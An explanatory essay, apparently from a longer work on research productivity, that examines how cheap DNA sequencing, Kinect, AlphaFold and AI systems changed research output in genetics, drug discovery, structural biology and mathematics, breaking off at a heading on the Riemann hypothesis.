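Scannell credits genetics with much of the improvement in drug research since 2010. Modern genetics depends on DNA sequencing, which determines the order of the four chemical bases (A, C, G and T) along a strand of DNA. The human genome is about 3 billion bases long. Sequencing has become much cheaper, and public records of its cost, the disease genes researchers have found and the drugs that followed can be used to check how far the gains extended beyond sequencing itself.

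### From one fragment to millions

In 1977 the British biochemist Frederick Sanger published the DNA sequencing method that laboratories used for most of the next three decades. *The sequence of sequencers* (Heather and Chain, 2016) describes how it works. The researcher mixes a few altered, radioactive bases with normal ones, and an enzyme uses the mixture to copy many identical pieces of DNA. When an altered base joins a growing copy, no further base can attach to it, so the copy ends there. This happens at random, so the mixture ends up with copies of every possible length. The researcher runs four such reactions, each with an altered version of a different base, and draws the copies from each through a separate lane of a gel, where shorter copies travel further. If a 57-base copy appears in the A lane, its 57th base is an A.

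At first, people exposed the gels to photographic film and read the bands by eye, as *A crash course in sequencing for a microbiologist* recounts. By the 1990s, machines read the bands. Each of the four altered bases carried a different coloured dye, so all four could share one lane, and a detector recorded the colours. Thin tubes called capillaries later replaced the gel slabs. But the chemistry was still Sanger's, and the machines still read only one fragment per capillary at a time, of at most about 1,000 bases.

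To sequence a genome, researchers break it into pieces, read the pieces and use a computer to join the reads where they overlap. At 500 bases per read, reading 3 billion bases six times takes 36 million reads. The US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) estimates that the first draft of the human genome, which an international project produced between April 1999 and June 2000, cost about $300 million.

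Massively parallel machines, also called next-generation sequencers, arrived in 2005. In Illumina's design, which came to dominate, the machine fixes millions of short DNA fragments to a glass surface and copies each one into a small cluster. It then adds coloured bases that temporarily block further growth, so each strand grows by exactly one base. A camera photographs the surface, and the colour of each cluster shows which base was just added. The machine then removes the dye and the block and starts the next round. Each round reads one base from millions of fragments at once.

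The reads are shorter, at 75 to 150 bases, so researchers cover the genome about 30 times instead of six. Researchers also depend on the finished human genome to work out where each read belongs.

### The cost of a genome, 2001 to 2022

NHGRI has tracked costs at the sequencing centres it funds. Wetterstrand and LoTempio print the whole series, from September 2001 to May 2022, in *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve*. The table divides the series into periods and compares each with Moore's law, under which the cost would halve every two years.

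| Period | Cost of a human genome, start and end | Actual fall | Time to halve | Fall under Moore's law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sept 2001 – Oct 2007 | $95.3 million to $7.1 million | 13-fold | 20 months | 8-fold |
| Oct 2007 – Oct 2011 | $7.1 million to $7,743 | 920-fold | 5 months | 4-fold |
| Oct 2011 – Jan 2015 | $7,743 to $3,970 | 2-fold | 40 months | 3-fold |
| Jan 2015 – Oct 2015 | $3,970 to $1,245 | 3-fold | 5 months | 1.3-fold |
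| Oct 2015 – May 2022 | $1,245 to $562 | 2-fold | 69 months | 10-fold |

The cost of DNA sequencing fell about 170,000-fold in less than 21 years, compared with roughly 1,300-fold under Moore's law. It was already falling somewhat faster than Moore's law before 2008, and the decline sped up sharply in January 2008, when the centres began to report costs from the new machines. The drop in 2015 came from an Illumina system that used largely the same chemistry but ran many instruments side by side. Apart from that drop, the cost since 2011 has fallen more slowly than Moore's law and more slowly than it did with Sanger's method.

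If the cost of sequencing a genome had kept falling at its pre-2008 rate, it would have been about $1.3 million in October 2011 and $14,000 in May 2022. The actual cost was about 170 times lower in 2011 and 26 times lower in 2022. The new machines thus made the cost fall much faster for about four years, but since then it has fallen more slowly than the old trend. This comparison may understate the new machines' effect, because Sanger's method might have reached its limits.

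The series has other weaknesses. For most of the period the centres sequenced few whole human genomes, and NHGRI calculated the cost of one from the cost of sequencing a million bases of any DNA. The figures leave out the cost of developing new sequencing technology, so they don't show how much research the fall in cost required. The product also changed. Wetterstrand and LoTempio remark that the $1,000 genome is a $1,000 alignment, a set of short reads matched to an existing reference. Newer machines that read much longer stretches cost more per genome, but their reads can be assembled without a reference. Wetterstrand and LoTempio therefore doubt that any single cost curve will replace the old one.

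Output rose even faster than cost fell. In the three years to October 2007, the NHGRI centres produced 110 to 130 billion bases a year. In the year to October 2011 they produced 326 trillion, about 2,600 times as much as four years earlier, although their combined budget had fallen from about $124 million to $110 million. Their total output since the start of the series was enough to cover 31 human genomes six times each by October 2007, and about 220,000 genomes 30 times each by May 2022. Output at the US Department of Energy's Joint Genome Institute also surged, from 43 billion bases in 2008 to 256 billion in 2009.

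### Disease genes

Researchers use sequencing to find the genes behind Mendelian diseases, which result from variants in a single gene. Before 2010 they usually worked out which stretch of chromosome the affected members of a family shared and then searched the genes in it. Cheap sequencing let them read the exome, the part of the genome that codes for proteins (about 1.5% of it), and compare patients across all genes at once.

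*GPAD* (Rahit, Avramovic and colleagues, 2024) presents software that extracts the date of each gene-disease discovery from the text of OMIM, a standard catalogue of genetic diseases. Researchers linked an average of 88 genes a year to diseases between 1990 and 2000, and about 150 a year just before exome sequencing. They linked about 255 a year between 2012 and 2016, and have linked about 150 a year since 2020.

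The discovery of genes for inherited retinal diseases shows the same rise and fall. According to *RetiGene*, researchers found about 11 of these genes a year until 2010. The rate then rose to a peak of about 26 a year. After 2018 it fell to about 8, and in 2024 researchers found only 6.

Researchers disagree about the reasons for the decline. Thousands of Mendelian diseases still have no known gene, so researchers can't have found the causes of all known genetic diseases by 2013, as Ehrhart, Willighagen and colleagues (2021) suggest in *A resource to explore the discovery of rare diseases and their causative genes*. Rahit and colleagues point to the pandemic, delays in updating the catalogue, and journals and curators becoming less willing to accept evidence from a single patient. The pandemic can hardly explain why retinal genes were still so scarce in 2024. *RetiGene* suggests that the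 remaining genes are harder to find because each accounts for fewer patients. In terms of the idea production function, faster discovery used up the easier genes sooner.

As with corn, the choice of measure matters. Rahit and colleagues count 5,236 confirmed links by the end of 2022, and their yearly averages imply about 2,500 at the start of 2010. The catalogue was therefore growing by roughly 6% a year before exome sequencing, 8% at the peak and 3% recently. The acceleration lasted less than a decade, whether measured by discoveries a year or by percentage growth. Discoveries a year rose 1.7-fold at most, while the cost of sequencing a genome fell more than a thousandfold.

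### Research that needed cheap sequencing

Some kinds of research were so small before 2008 that they hardly had a growth rate to change. One was metagenomics, which sequences all the DNA in a sample of soil, water or faeces, including DNA from microbes that nobody can grow in a laboratory. In the third quarter of 2010, a single project on the microbes of the human body used 22% of the NHGRI centres' output. That was more sequence than the centres had produced in total up to early 2008.

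Ancient DNA also suits the new machines, because it has usually broken into short fragments already. Researchers published a draft of the Neanderthal genome in 2010. During the Covid-19 pandemic, public health laboratories sequenced millions of coronavirus samples to track new variants. Sequencing that many samples with Sanger's method would have been far too expensive.

Hall had these new tasks in mind when she objected to models with a fixed list of tasks. They are probably among the most valuable results of cheap sequencing, but a percentage growth rate that starts near zero is a poor measure of their value. Like FORTRAN, cheap sequencing also let more people do the work. Wetterstrand and LoTempio note that many research groups now do work once confined to a few large centres.

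### The bottleneck moves to interpretation

A typical person's DNA differs from the reference genome at 4 to 5 million places, according to Ehrhart and colleagues. A doctor diagnosing a child's genetic disease has to find the one or two differences that cause it. *Model Organisms Facilitate Rare Disease Diagnosis and Therapeutic Research*, a review written after exome sequencing became routine, reports that the method found a cause in only 25% to 30% of clinical cases.

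Researchers who suspect that a gene causes a disease often need a second patient with a variant in the same gene and similar symptoms. If the disease has only a handful of known cases, that patient may live on another continent. International matching services now help laboratories find each other's cases. Fewer than five unrelated patients were behind 82% of the discoveries for which Rahit and colleagues could extract the number of patients. Researchers also test suspected genes in mice, zebrafish or flies, as they did for 70% of the discoveries that relied on a single patient or family. *Strategies to Uplift Novel Mendelian Gene Discovery for Improved Clinical Outcomes* concludes that the pace of discovery now depends on how long it takes to assemble patients, run experiments and publish.

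Sboner and colleagues (2011) divided the cost of a sequencing project into sample collection, sequencing, data management and later analysis, and projected that analysis would replace sequencing as the main expense by about 2020. NHGRI cannot confirm this forecast from its own cost series, which excludes the work of assembling reads, identifying variants and interpreting them.

An example shows why the shift was likely. Suppose interpreting a genome takes $1,000 of an expert's time. In October 2007 this would have added almost nothing to the $7.1 million cost of sequencing. In May 2022 it would have been 64% of the total, so even free sequencing would have reduced the total by only 36%.

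Researchers study common diseases such as diabetes with genome-wide association studies, which compare the DNA of many thousands of people with and without a disease. The results are also hard to interpret, because these studies usually identify a stretch of DNA and researchers then have to work out which nearby gene is responsible. Falaguera, McDonagh and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal trends in evidence supporting novel drug target discovery*, dated 28 million pieces of evidence connecting genes to diseases. Genetic associations have risen sharply in recent years, but most new ones fall in regions that earlier studies had already linked to disease, so the number of new potential drug targets has not risen as much.

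### Genetic support for drug targets

A person born with an unusually active or inactive gene resembles a patient who has taken a drug that targets that gene's protein for life. Genetic evidence can therefore show whether a target matters in people before any trial. It has higher "predictive validity", in Scannell and Bosley's terms, than many laboratory tests. The best-known success is *PCSK9*, a gene in which some mutations cause very high cholesterol. Two drugs that block its protein reached the American market 12 years after researchers discovered those mutations, according to *Neuronal Circuit-Based Computer Modeling as a Phenotypic Strategy for CNS R&D*.

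In 2015 Nelson and colleagues compared past drug projects with genetic data and concluded that targets with genetic support were twice as likely to lead to approved drugs. King, Davis and Degner (2019) repeated the analysis with newer data in *Are drug targets with genetic support twice as likely to be approved?* and found that the advantage was more than twofold when the responsible gene was clear.

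The largest of these comparisons is by Minikel, Painter and colleagues (2024), in *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*, who took 29,476 combinations of a drug target and a disease from a commercial database. A combination had genetic support if researchers had linked the target's gene to that disease or a very similar one. Minikel and colleagues then calculated

relative success = chance of approval with genetic support / chance of approval without it

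for projects that had entered Phase I. The ratio was 2.6 overall and 3.7 for genes behind Mendelian diseases. In most areas of medicine, the advantage was largest in Phases II and III, where a drug has to work. The ratio also rose with confidence that researchers had identified the right gene, which is direct evidence that interpretation matters. *The Human Pleiotropic Map of GWAS Associations and Therapeutic Implications* later obtained a ratio of 2.76 from a larger set of association studies.

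All these estimates are retrospective, and most of the genetic support came to light after the drug project had begun, so the comparison doesn't show what happens when a company picks a target because of its genetics. King and colleagues did find, however, that Mendelian evidence predicted later successes. The 2.6 figure is also hard for others to check because it relies on proprietary data, a problem that *ct-validation* addresses with open software that works on public databases. Sequencing doesn't account for all of the advantage either. The association studies that Minikel and colleagues used relied mostly on cheaper chips that test known variants, although sequencing helped to catalogue those variants.

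Genetic support has had little effect on the industry's overall success rate, even with a ratio of 2.6, because only 4.8% of the combinations in active trials have it. If the ratio reflects cause and effect, that share raises the average chance of success by about 8% (0.048 × 1.6). If half of all projects had genetic support, the average would be about 1.7 times its present level.

Companies have taken 1.1% of the genetically supported combinations into trials. In *Disease stages and therapeutic hypotheses*, Mortberg, Vallabh and Minikel (2022) found that for four diseases that destroy nerve cells, the share of trials testing genetically supported targets had not increased, although the number of known genetic links had. But many genetic links may not be useful. Of 19 genes behind inherited forms of diabetes, 4 are targets of approved drugs for type 2 diabetes. Association studies had implicated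 862 genes in type 2 diabetes, and these included only 3 more targets of approved drugs.

### From gene to treatment

Where genetic evidence did come first, Minikel and colleagues report an average of 13 years from the genetic discovery to the first trial and 21 years to approval. *The clinical trials puzzle* measured from the discovery of the protein and found a similar delay, with 16 years to the first trial and another 6 to the first approval. These averages include only projects that reached those stages. If approval takes 21 years, a gene discovered in the peak year of 2013 would lead to an approved drug in 2034, so it is too early to conclude that the burst of discoveries failed to produce treatments.

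Few treatments have appeared so far. In *Unveiling the depth of the knowledge gap*, Ardigò, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) examined 5,257 rare diseases other than cancers. Only 129 (2.5%) had a product with European approval as a rare-disease drug, and half had published research but no registered trial. The study excluded 542 diseases whose history did not follow the usual order from publication to approval, so the true share may differ somewhat. Falaguera and colleagues found that the number of new targets entering trials each year has declined. More hopefully, they also found that since about 2015, genetic and other biological evidence for new targets has tended to appear before the drug's approval rather than after it. Better data explain part of this change, but companies may also be choosing targets differently.

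Cheaper sequencing has less effect on outcomes further removed from sequencing itself, because each later outcome depends on more work that sequencing doesn't speed up. A laboratory can sequence more bases by buying more machines. To find more disease genes, it also needs patients and experiments, and the supply of easy cases is shrinking. To develop a drug, a company needs a molecule that acts on the protein safely, and then years of trials.

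Figures from Ehrhart and colleagues allow a rough estimate of the limit. In the early 1990s, doctors had typically known a disease for up to 37 years before researchers found its gene. Since 2014 the typical gap has been close to zero, partly because researchers now often describe a new disease and its gene in the same paper. If these figures are taken at face value and getting from gene to drug takes 21 years, the path from recognizing a disease to having a drug has shortened from 58 years to 21, making it about 2.8 times faster. Even free, instant sequencing could hardly shorten the remaining 21 years.

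## Machine learning as a research instrument since 2010

The falling cost of sequencing shows only how quickly an instrument improved, but economists have studied what individual researchers did with two tools based on machine learning. Machine learning programs find patterns in examples instead of applying rules that a programmer wrote. The tools are Microsoft's Kinect, a games accessory that tracks people's movements, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

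### Microsoft's Kinect

Microsoft launched Kinect in November 2010 to let people control its Xbox console by moving their bodies. The device combined a colour camera, a depth sensor and pattern-recognition software. Within a week, a Spanish student had released a program that let ordinary computers read its data. Until then, researchers who wanted a computer to track movement in 3D had to write much of the software themselves, and suitable cameras cost $10,000 to $20,000. Kinect cost $150 and automated a large part of the programming.

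Hardly anyone had expected Kinect, a toy, to become a research instrument, so researchers had not chosen their fields with it in mind. Furman and Teodoridis (2020), in *Automation, Research Technology, and Researchers’ Trajectories*, used this surprise to measure Kinect's effect. From a large database of papers in computer science and electrical engineering, they identified researchers who had published on motion sensing before Kinect and newcomers who first did so after its release. They matched each group with other researchers who had similar earlier output, numbers of co-authors and ranges of topics.

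| Group | Papers a year, 2007–2010 | Papers a year, 2011–2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Established motion-sensing researchers | 1.18 | 1.25 |
| Researchers matched with them | 1.21 | 1.15 |
| Newcomers to motion sensing | 1.07 | 1.68 |
| Researchers matched with them | 1.09 | 1.02 |

Furman and Teodoridis estimate that Kinect raised established researchers' output by 9% and newcomers' by 65%, after adjusting for career stage and general trends. Weighting papers by citations gives similar results, so the extra papers were not obviously weaker.

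Kinect took over a core part of the specialists' work, yet they published more. One researcher told Furman and Teodoridis that the field had moved from obtaining data on shape and motion to using it in robots and other applications. As with FORTRAN, the tool replaced specialists at one task and helped them with others, and people who had lacked the specialist skill gained the most.

The 65% figure is less reliable than the 9% figure. Someone who writes more papers for any reason is more likely to write at least one on motion sensing, and one such paper was enough to count as a newcomer. Newcomers also published 36% more on other subjects. Furman and Teodoridis see this as a benefit of the tool, but it could also be explained by Kinect being tried by people whose careers were already advancing quickly. Authors who were new to the database provide better evidence that the tool attracted people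 to motion-sensing research. The share of them who published on motion sensing in their first year rose from 1.0% in 2010 to 2.5% in 2014.

The number of distinct topics a researcher wrote about each year also rose, by 5% for established researchers and 43% for newcomers. These increases are smaller than the increases in papers, so much of the added variety may come from writing more papers. But some of it reflected a real change in subject. For example, one newcomer who had worked on sound waves began combining audio and video to detect seizures in infants.

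The gains appeared in 2011 and lasted through the few years of available data, which is too short a period to tell a level effect from a growth effect. Paper counts also don't show whether computer tracking of movement improved faster than before.

### What AlphaFold predicts

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. DNA encodes the order of the amino acids, so cheap sequencing made that order easy to find. But finding the shape by experiment still takes months to years and can cost $100,000 or more, according to *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026). Since the 1970s, experimenters have worked out about 130,000 different structures, which cover less than 0.1% of known proteins.

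AlphaFold2, which Google DeepMind presented in 2020, predicts a protein's shape from the order of its amino acids. It compares the protein with related ones in many organisms. If two positions in the chain tend to change together as proteins evolve, they probably lie close together in the folded protein. The program learned from structures determined by experiment how to turn these patterns into a three-dimensional model, and it gives a confidence score for each part of its prediction.

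Every two years, researchers test programs that predict protein structures on structures that experimenters have found but not yet published. Until 2016, the winning team's average score rarely exceeded 40 out of 100. AlphaFold2 scored almost 90, a score that the assessors had long treated as matching the accuracy of an experiment. DeepMind released the software and 365,000 predictions in July 2021, and a year later the company's free database covered more than 200 million proteins.

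Predicting a single shape for a protein still leaves much of structural biology undone. Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed* explains that many proteins switch between shapes as they work, and that researchers still struggle to predict those changes or how other molecules will bind. Hill and Stein cite a comparison of about 100 structures in which roughly 10% of the amino acids AlphaFold2 placed with very high confidence were meaningfully out of position.

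### Whether AlphaFold replaced experiments

Hill and Stein found that the number of new experimental structures had barely changed up to early 2024, which suggests that AlphaFold2 had not replaced structural biologists. Leading journals also kept publishing the structures at a similar rate. More than 60% of the latest structures came from data collected after the predictions appeared, so researchers were not just finishing old projects. AlphaFold2's average confidence score for the proteins they studied fell by only about one point out of 100, so they had not moved to proteins that it predicts badly either.

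The way they worked did change. In X-ray crystallography, the most common experimental method, researchers fire X-rays at a crystal of the protein and reconstruct its shape from the pattern of scattered rays. The pattern lacks some of the necessary information, so they usually begin with a starting model, typically the known structure of a similar protein. Researchers used to begin this way about 40 percentage points less often for proteins without a similar known structure than for other proteins. By early 2024, the gap was below 10 points. More than half of the reported starting models for these unfamiliar proteins came from AlphaFold2.

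Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science*, found that researchers who built on AlphaFold2 submitted 45% to 49% more experimental structures than comparable researchers who did not. This is an association, and more ambitious laboratories may have adopted the tool first. Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, report that papers citing AlphaFold2 account for 20.5% of the structures deposited in 2024. Even if AlphaFold2 caused the whole difference between the two groups of researchers, so that a third of those structures would not otherwise have been produced, the field's total output rose by only about 7%, which would be hard to see in Hill and Stein's data.

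Mohnen and Gans (2026), in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, compared proteins that AlphaFold2 predicts well with proteins it predicts badly. The number of new experimental structures rose by 41% for a protein with a confident prediction along its whole length, relative to a protein with no confident prediction. This is a difference between proteins, so the total could stay nearly flat if work moved from one kind to the other. Hill and Stein's counting method may also leave out some of the increase. When a team deposits the same protein many times on one day, perhaps with a different drug molecule attached each time, they count it once. Mohnen and Gans found that structures of this kind, showing proteins bound to other molecules or in new shapes, were among those that increased most.

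Researchers disagree about whether AlphaFold2 led experimenters toward unfamiliar proteins. Mohnen and Gans found a 64% rise in further structures of proteins that experimenters had already solved, but no rise in first structures. Experimenters who chose unsolved proteins tended to pick close relatives of solved ones. Sun and colleagues, by contrast, found that the share of projects devoted to new kinds of protein, which had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year, stopped falling after AlphaFold2. By late 2024, the share was 4.4 points higher than the old trend implied.

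Both methods have weaknesses. Sun and colleagues compare two periods, so anything else that changed around 2021 could have contributed to the shift they found, although it appears mainly in papers that cite AlphaFold2. Mohnen and Gans compare proteins within the same years and adjust for differences between them, but AlphaFold2 tends to predict best where researchers already know a lot, and the adjustments may not fully remove that difference. Even on the more favourable estimate, AlphaFold2 halted a decline but did not produce a surge of first structures.

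AlphaFold2 therefore changed the work of structural biologists without replacing them, at least in its first few years. It replaced one task, finding an approximate first shape, and made several later experiments easier. Hill and Stein warn that scientists' incentives may partly explain this, because people with secure jobs may keep doing the experiments they trained for even when a prediction would be enough.

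### Collaboration and downstream research

Zhao, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of AI in Facilitating Interdisciplinary Collaboration*, compared 692 senior structural biologists who used AlphaFold with 2,822 who did not. Adoption increased collaboration with computer scientists by 0.48%, and they found no effect on collaboration with other disciplines. They date the change from 2020, more than a year before AlphaFold2 became available, which would dilute any effect. But a small effect is plausible, because biologists can download predictions without running the program and so may not need help from computer scientists.

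Other biologists used the predictions to study what proteins do. Hill and Stein compared proteins that had no experimental structure before AlphaFold2 with proteins that did, for which a prediction added little. Excluding papers that reported structures, the number of papers on the unsolved proteins rose by 16% to 25% relative to the number on the solved ones. By 2024 the difference had grown to between 35% and 40%. In one case, researchers used a prediction to infer that a little-known protein might help zebrafish sperm recognise an egg, then confirmed its role by experiment.

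A relative increase can exaggerate the gain for biology as a whole, because some researchers may only have switched proteins. Before AlphaFold2, about 8% of the proteins in the database had an experimental structure, and each of these had 9 to 18 times as many papers as an unsolved one, so unsolved proteins made up roughly 40% to 55% of the papers. If work on solved proteins continued as before, the average increase of 16% to 25% for unsolved proteins raised the total number of papers by about 6% to 14%.

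Hill and Stein found no similar shift in early drug research. They counted published tests of whether potential drug molecules bind to a protein, and found that proteins with newly predicted structures gained no detectable share of these tests up to 2024. The estimate is imprecise and leaves out drug companies' unpublished work, but it fits the experience with AI-discovered drugs. Knowing a protein's structure helps chemists design a drug molecule, but biologists first have to show that the protein matters in a disease.

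Ampudia Vicente and Richardson found more encouraging evidence of practical uses. Papers linked to AlphaFold2 were twice as likely as other structural biology papers to be cited in clinical articles, and patents were 23% to 34% more likely to cite the papers and researchers that built on it. But other recent advances in structural biology had similar links to patents. Citations also show that someone found the work relevant, but they don't show that it led to a treatment.

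The economic model in *AI in Science* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2026) divides research into four stages: generating questions, ideas and designs, and then testing them. It multiplies the productivity of the stages to get the productivity of the whole, so a weak stage lowers the total, but a tenfold gain at any one stage still raises it tenfold. AlphaFold2 made one step thousands of times cheaper but had much smaller effects on the steps around it. Jones's model, in which slow tasks limit the benefit of fast ones, fits this record better.

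### Why dependence on computers could change growth

Most research spending pays for people. In American universities, capital equipment and software made up about 4% of direct research spending, and about 6% in science and engineering. In *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022) asked whether research that uses deep learning, the kind of machine learning behind AlphaFold, relies more on capital than other research. They collected 151 image-recognition models from 2012 to 2021 and estimated how performance depended on computing power and the researchers' skill. They concluded that research using deep learning would be about five times as capital-intensive as current American research in science and engineering.

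This could matter for growth because capital can grow faster than the number of researchers. To see how, one can add research capital to the idea production function:

growth of A = θ · S^λ · K^κ · A^−β

Here S counts only people, K is research capital such as computers, and κ (kappa) measures how strongly progress depends on that capital. In the long run, the number of researchers grows at the same rate n as the workforce. Capital grows at about g + n, because investment keeps pace with an economy that expands through both better technology and more workers. Growth is steady when λn + κ(g + n) = βg, and so

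steady growth g = (λ + κ)n / (β − κ).

When κ is zero, this reduces to the earlier formula, λn/β. A higher κ raises the numerator and lowers the denominator. The denominator falls because better technology makes the economy richer, a richer economy buys more research capital, and that capital improves technology further. A permanent rise in κ therefore raises the long-run growth rate.

If laboratories divide their budgets efficiently, capital's share is κ / (κ + λ). The table compares a share of 6% with one five times as large, for a workforce that grows by 1% a year. The first row uses Besiroglu and colleagues' illustrative values of λ and β.

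| Assumptions | Steady growth with a 6% capital share | With a 30% capital share |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.4, β = 0.5 | 0.90% | 1.74% |
| The same, but λ falls by as much as κ rises | 0.90% | 1.14% |
| λ = 0.75, β = 2.4, as in the earlier worked example | 0.34% | 0.52% |

Besiroglu and colleagues estimate that productivity growth would be 1.7 to 2 times its average over the past 70 years if deep learning spread throughout American R&D. The first row gives a similar increase. In the second row, the gain is much smaller if progress comes to depend less on people as it depends more on machines.

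Findings about image recognition may not generalize to all of science. Image-recognition researchers can test an idea on the same computers that run it, and adding computing power reliably improves accuracy, whereas drug researchers have to wait to see how patients respond. A field can also adopt deep learning without becoming much more capital-intensive itself, as biology did with AlphaFold. DeepMind paid for the computing, and most biologists could download the results free and spend their budgets as before.

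### More papers, fewer topics

Hao and colleagues (*Nature*, 2026) studied natural science papers from 1980 to 2025 and found that researchers who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who didn't, while the range of topics under study shrank by 4.63%. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) cites these figures as evidence that AI may concentrate research on well-explored subjects with plenty of data.

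The threefold gap probably comes more from differences between the researchers who use AI and those who do not than from AI itself. Large, well-funded groups publish more and can adopt new methods sooner. When Ampudia Vicente and Richardson matched researchers with similar earlier careers, those who built on AlphaFold2 published only 2.5% more, and laboratories that did so published 5.1% more. AlphaFold is only one AI tool, so these figures are not directly comparable with the threefold gap, but they suggest that much of the gap existed before anyone used AI.

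The narrowing of topics is compatible with the Kinect study, in which researchers branched out. Suppose four scientists each study a different topic, and a new tool then leads all of them to the same two topics. Each scientist now covers two topics instead of one, but the group covers only two instead of four. Sun and colleagues argue that whether a tool narrows or broadens the range of topics depends on where it adds the most information. A tool that works best where data are plentiful draws people to familiar subjects, while one that also works where data are scarce can draw them away.

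Bazzichi and colleagues propose competition between firms as another reason for narrowing. In their model, AI makes it easier to combine distant ideas, which encourages ambitious projects. But AI also helps rivals replace each new product sooner, which reduces the reward for a risky breakthrough. Once AI performs enough of the research, firms may prefer small, safe improvements. Bazzichi and colleagues have not tested this theoretical result on actual firms.

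The number of papers is an especially poor guide to the pace of research when AI makes papers easier to write. arXiv, a website where scientists post papers before formal review, reported in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (October 2026) that monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026, and that its moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". On 1 October arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month, which it called a stopgap in response to AI. Submissions still rose to 42,152 that month, according to *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (Times Higher Education, November 2026).

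Even if the number of papers doubles, knowledge in physics, mathematics and computer science does not necessarily grow twice as fast, because a count gives a paper that adds little the same weight as an AI-written proof that settles an old problem. Some of the additional papers are surely valuable. Nobody knows how much of the increase AI caused.

Too many papers can even slow research down, since people have to read and check them. In *Does AI speed up research?*, Iyer describes a cycle that Bergstrom and Gross have modelled. More submissions exhaust reviewers, who then make more mistakes, so researchers with weak papers see a better chance of acceptance and submit even more. AI can help with reviewing too, but if it speeds up writing more than checking, the review queue grows.

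Counting discoveries instead of papers would avoid part of this problem, if the data are sound. A widely cited 2024 paper, *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, reported that AI helped scientists in a company's materials laboratory discover 44% more materials. In 2025 MIT, where the paper's author had been a doctoral student, announced that it had no confidence in the paper's data or findings.

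## Computers in mathematics, from the four-colour theorem to 2026

A mathematical proof contains all the evidence for its conclusion, so readers don't have to trust the mathematician's data. For half a century, mathematicians used computers to carry out parts of arguments that people had designed. In 2026, AI systems began to find the arguments for important proofs on their own.

### Checking cases

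According to the four-colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two regions with a common border have the same colour. Mathematicians had tried to prove this since the 1850s. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois succeeded in 1976 with the help of a computer.

Mathematicians trying to prove the four-colour theorem imagined the smallest map that would need a fifth colour and tried to show that it could not exist. Suppose it contained a region with only three neighbours. One could shrink that region to a point, colour the smaller map with four colours, and restore the region in a colour its neighbours don't use. The original map would then need only four colours, which is a contradiction. Mathematicians call an arrangement reducible if an argument like this rules it out. Every map has a region with at most five neighbours, and in 1879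 Alfred Kempe tried to show that all such regions were reducible, but his argument failed for regions with five neighbours.

Appel and Haken replaced the troublesome region with more than 1,800 larger arrangements. Working largely by hand, they showed that any counterexample must contain at least one of them. The computer then spent over 1,000 hours confirming that every arrangement was reducible. In Jones's model, the computer substituted for people at one very long task, while Appel and Haken devised the strategy.

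Computer algebra programs, which spread from the late 1960s, work with formulas instead of numbers. They can factor a polynomial or find an exact integral in seconds, which lets mathematicians try many more examples. Proof assistants check every step of a proof written in a formal language. Lean is the best known among mathematicians and comes with Mathlib, a large library of definitions and theorems that experts have checked.

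For a long time, proof assistants added to mathematicians' work. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998 that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the usual greengrocer's pile, but it relied on so much computation that the referees could not fully check it. He and his colleagues worked from 2003 to 2014 to produce a formal version. AI now does much of the work of writing formal proofs. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, explains that mathematicians with a subscription to a leading AI model can now verify their own papers.

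Nobody knows how much the older tools sped up mathematics, because the field has no measure of progress comparable to transistors per chip. The computer clearly brought the four-colour theorem forward, since in the decades that followed nobody found a proof that people could check by hand. But few famous problems break down into a finite list of cases. Computer algebra helped more people, though Amdahl's law limits the gain. If calculation took a fifth of a mathematician's time, doing it instantly would make the work only 1.25 times faster.

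### OpenAI's October release

In May 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model helped disprove a geometry conjecture that Paul Erdős had posed 80 years earlier, as Marcus describes in *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest headlines*. In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. De Toffoli and Duede write in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that the solution set off a heated dispute over how much people and AI had each contributed.

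People did less of the work in the next case. On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an internal model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems (TechSpot, *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*, 2026), so it solved or made progress on about 9% of them.

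Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved, or about 6% of all the problems it tried. It counted another 27% as solved in special cases. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples, which a computer can sometimes find by searching, whereas a general proof needs an argument that covers every case. Leech and his colleagues judged at least three results worthy of a Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics.

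The average result used the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that this cost $100 to $1,000. There were nearly 11 attempts for each one that made progress, so if failures cost as much as successes, the cost per result rises to between $1,100 and $11,000. Even $11,000 is much less than the cost of employing a mathematician for a year.

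OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one, and the other two depended on it. None of the three had Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog. About 45% of the manuscripts did have Lean code, but in around 38 of the 290 cases that Buzzard counts, it covers intermediate results at most, not the paper's main theorem. Therefore, probably fewer than 40% of the manuscripts had a formal proof of their main result. Fourteen other papers needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level.

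### The Riemann hypothesis

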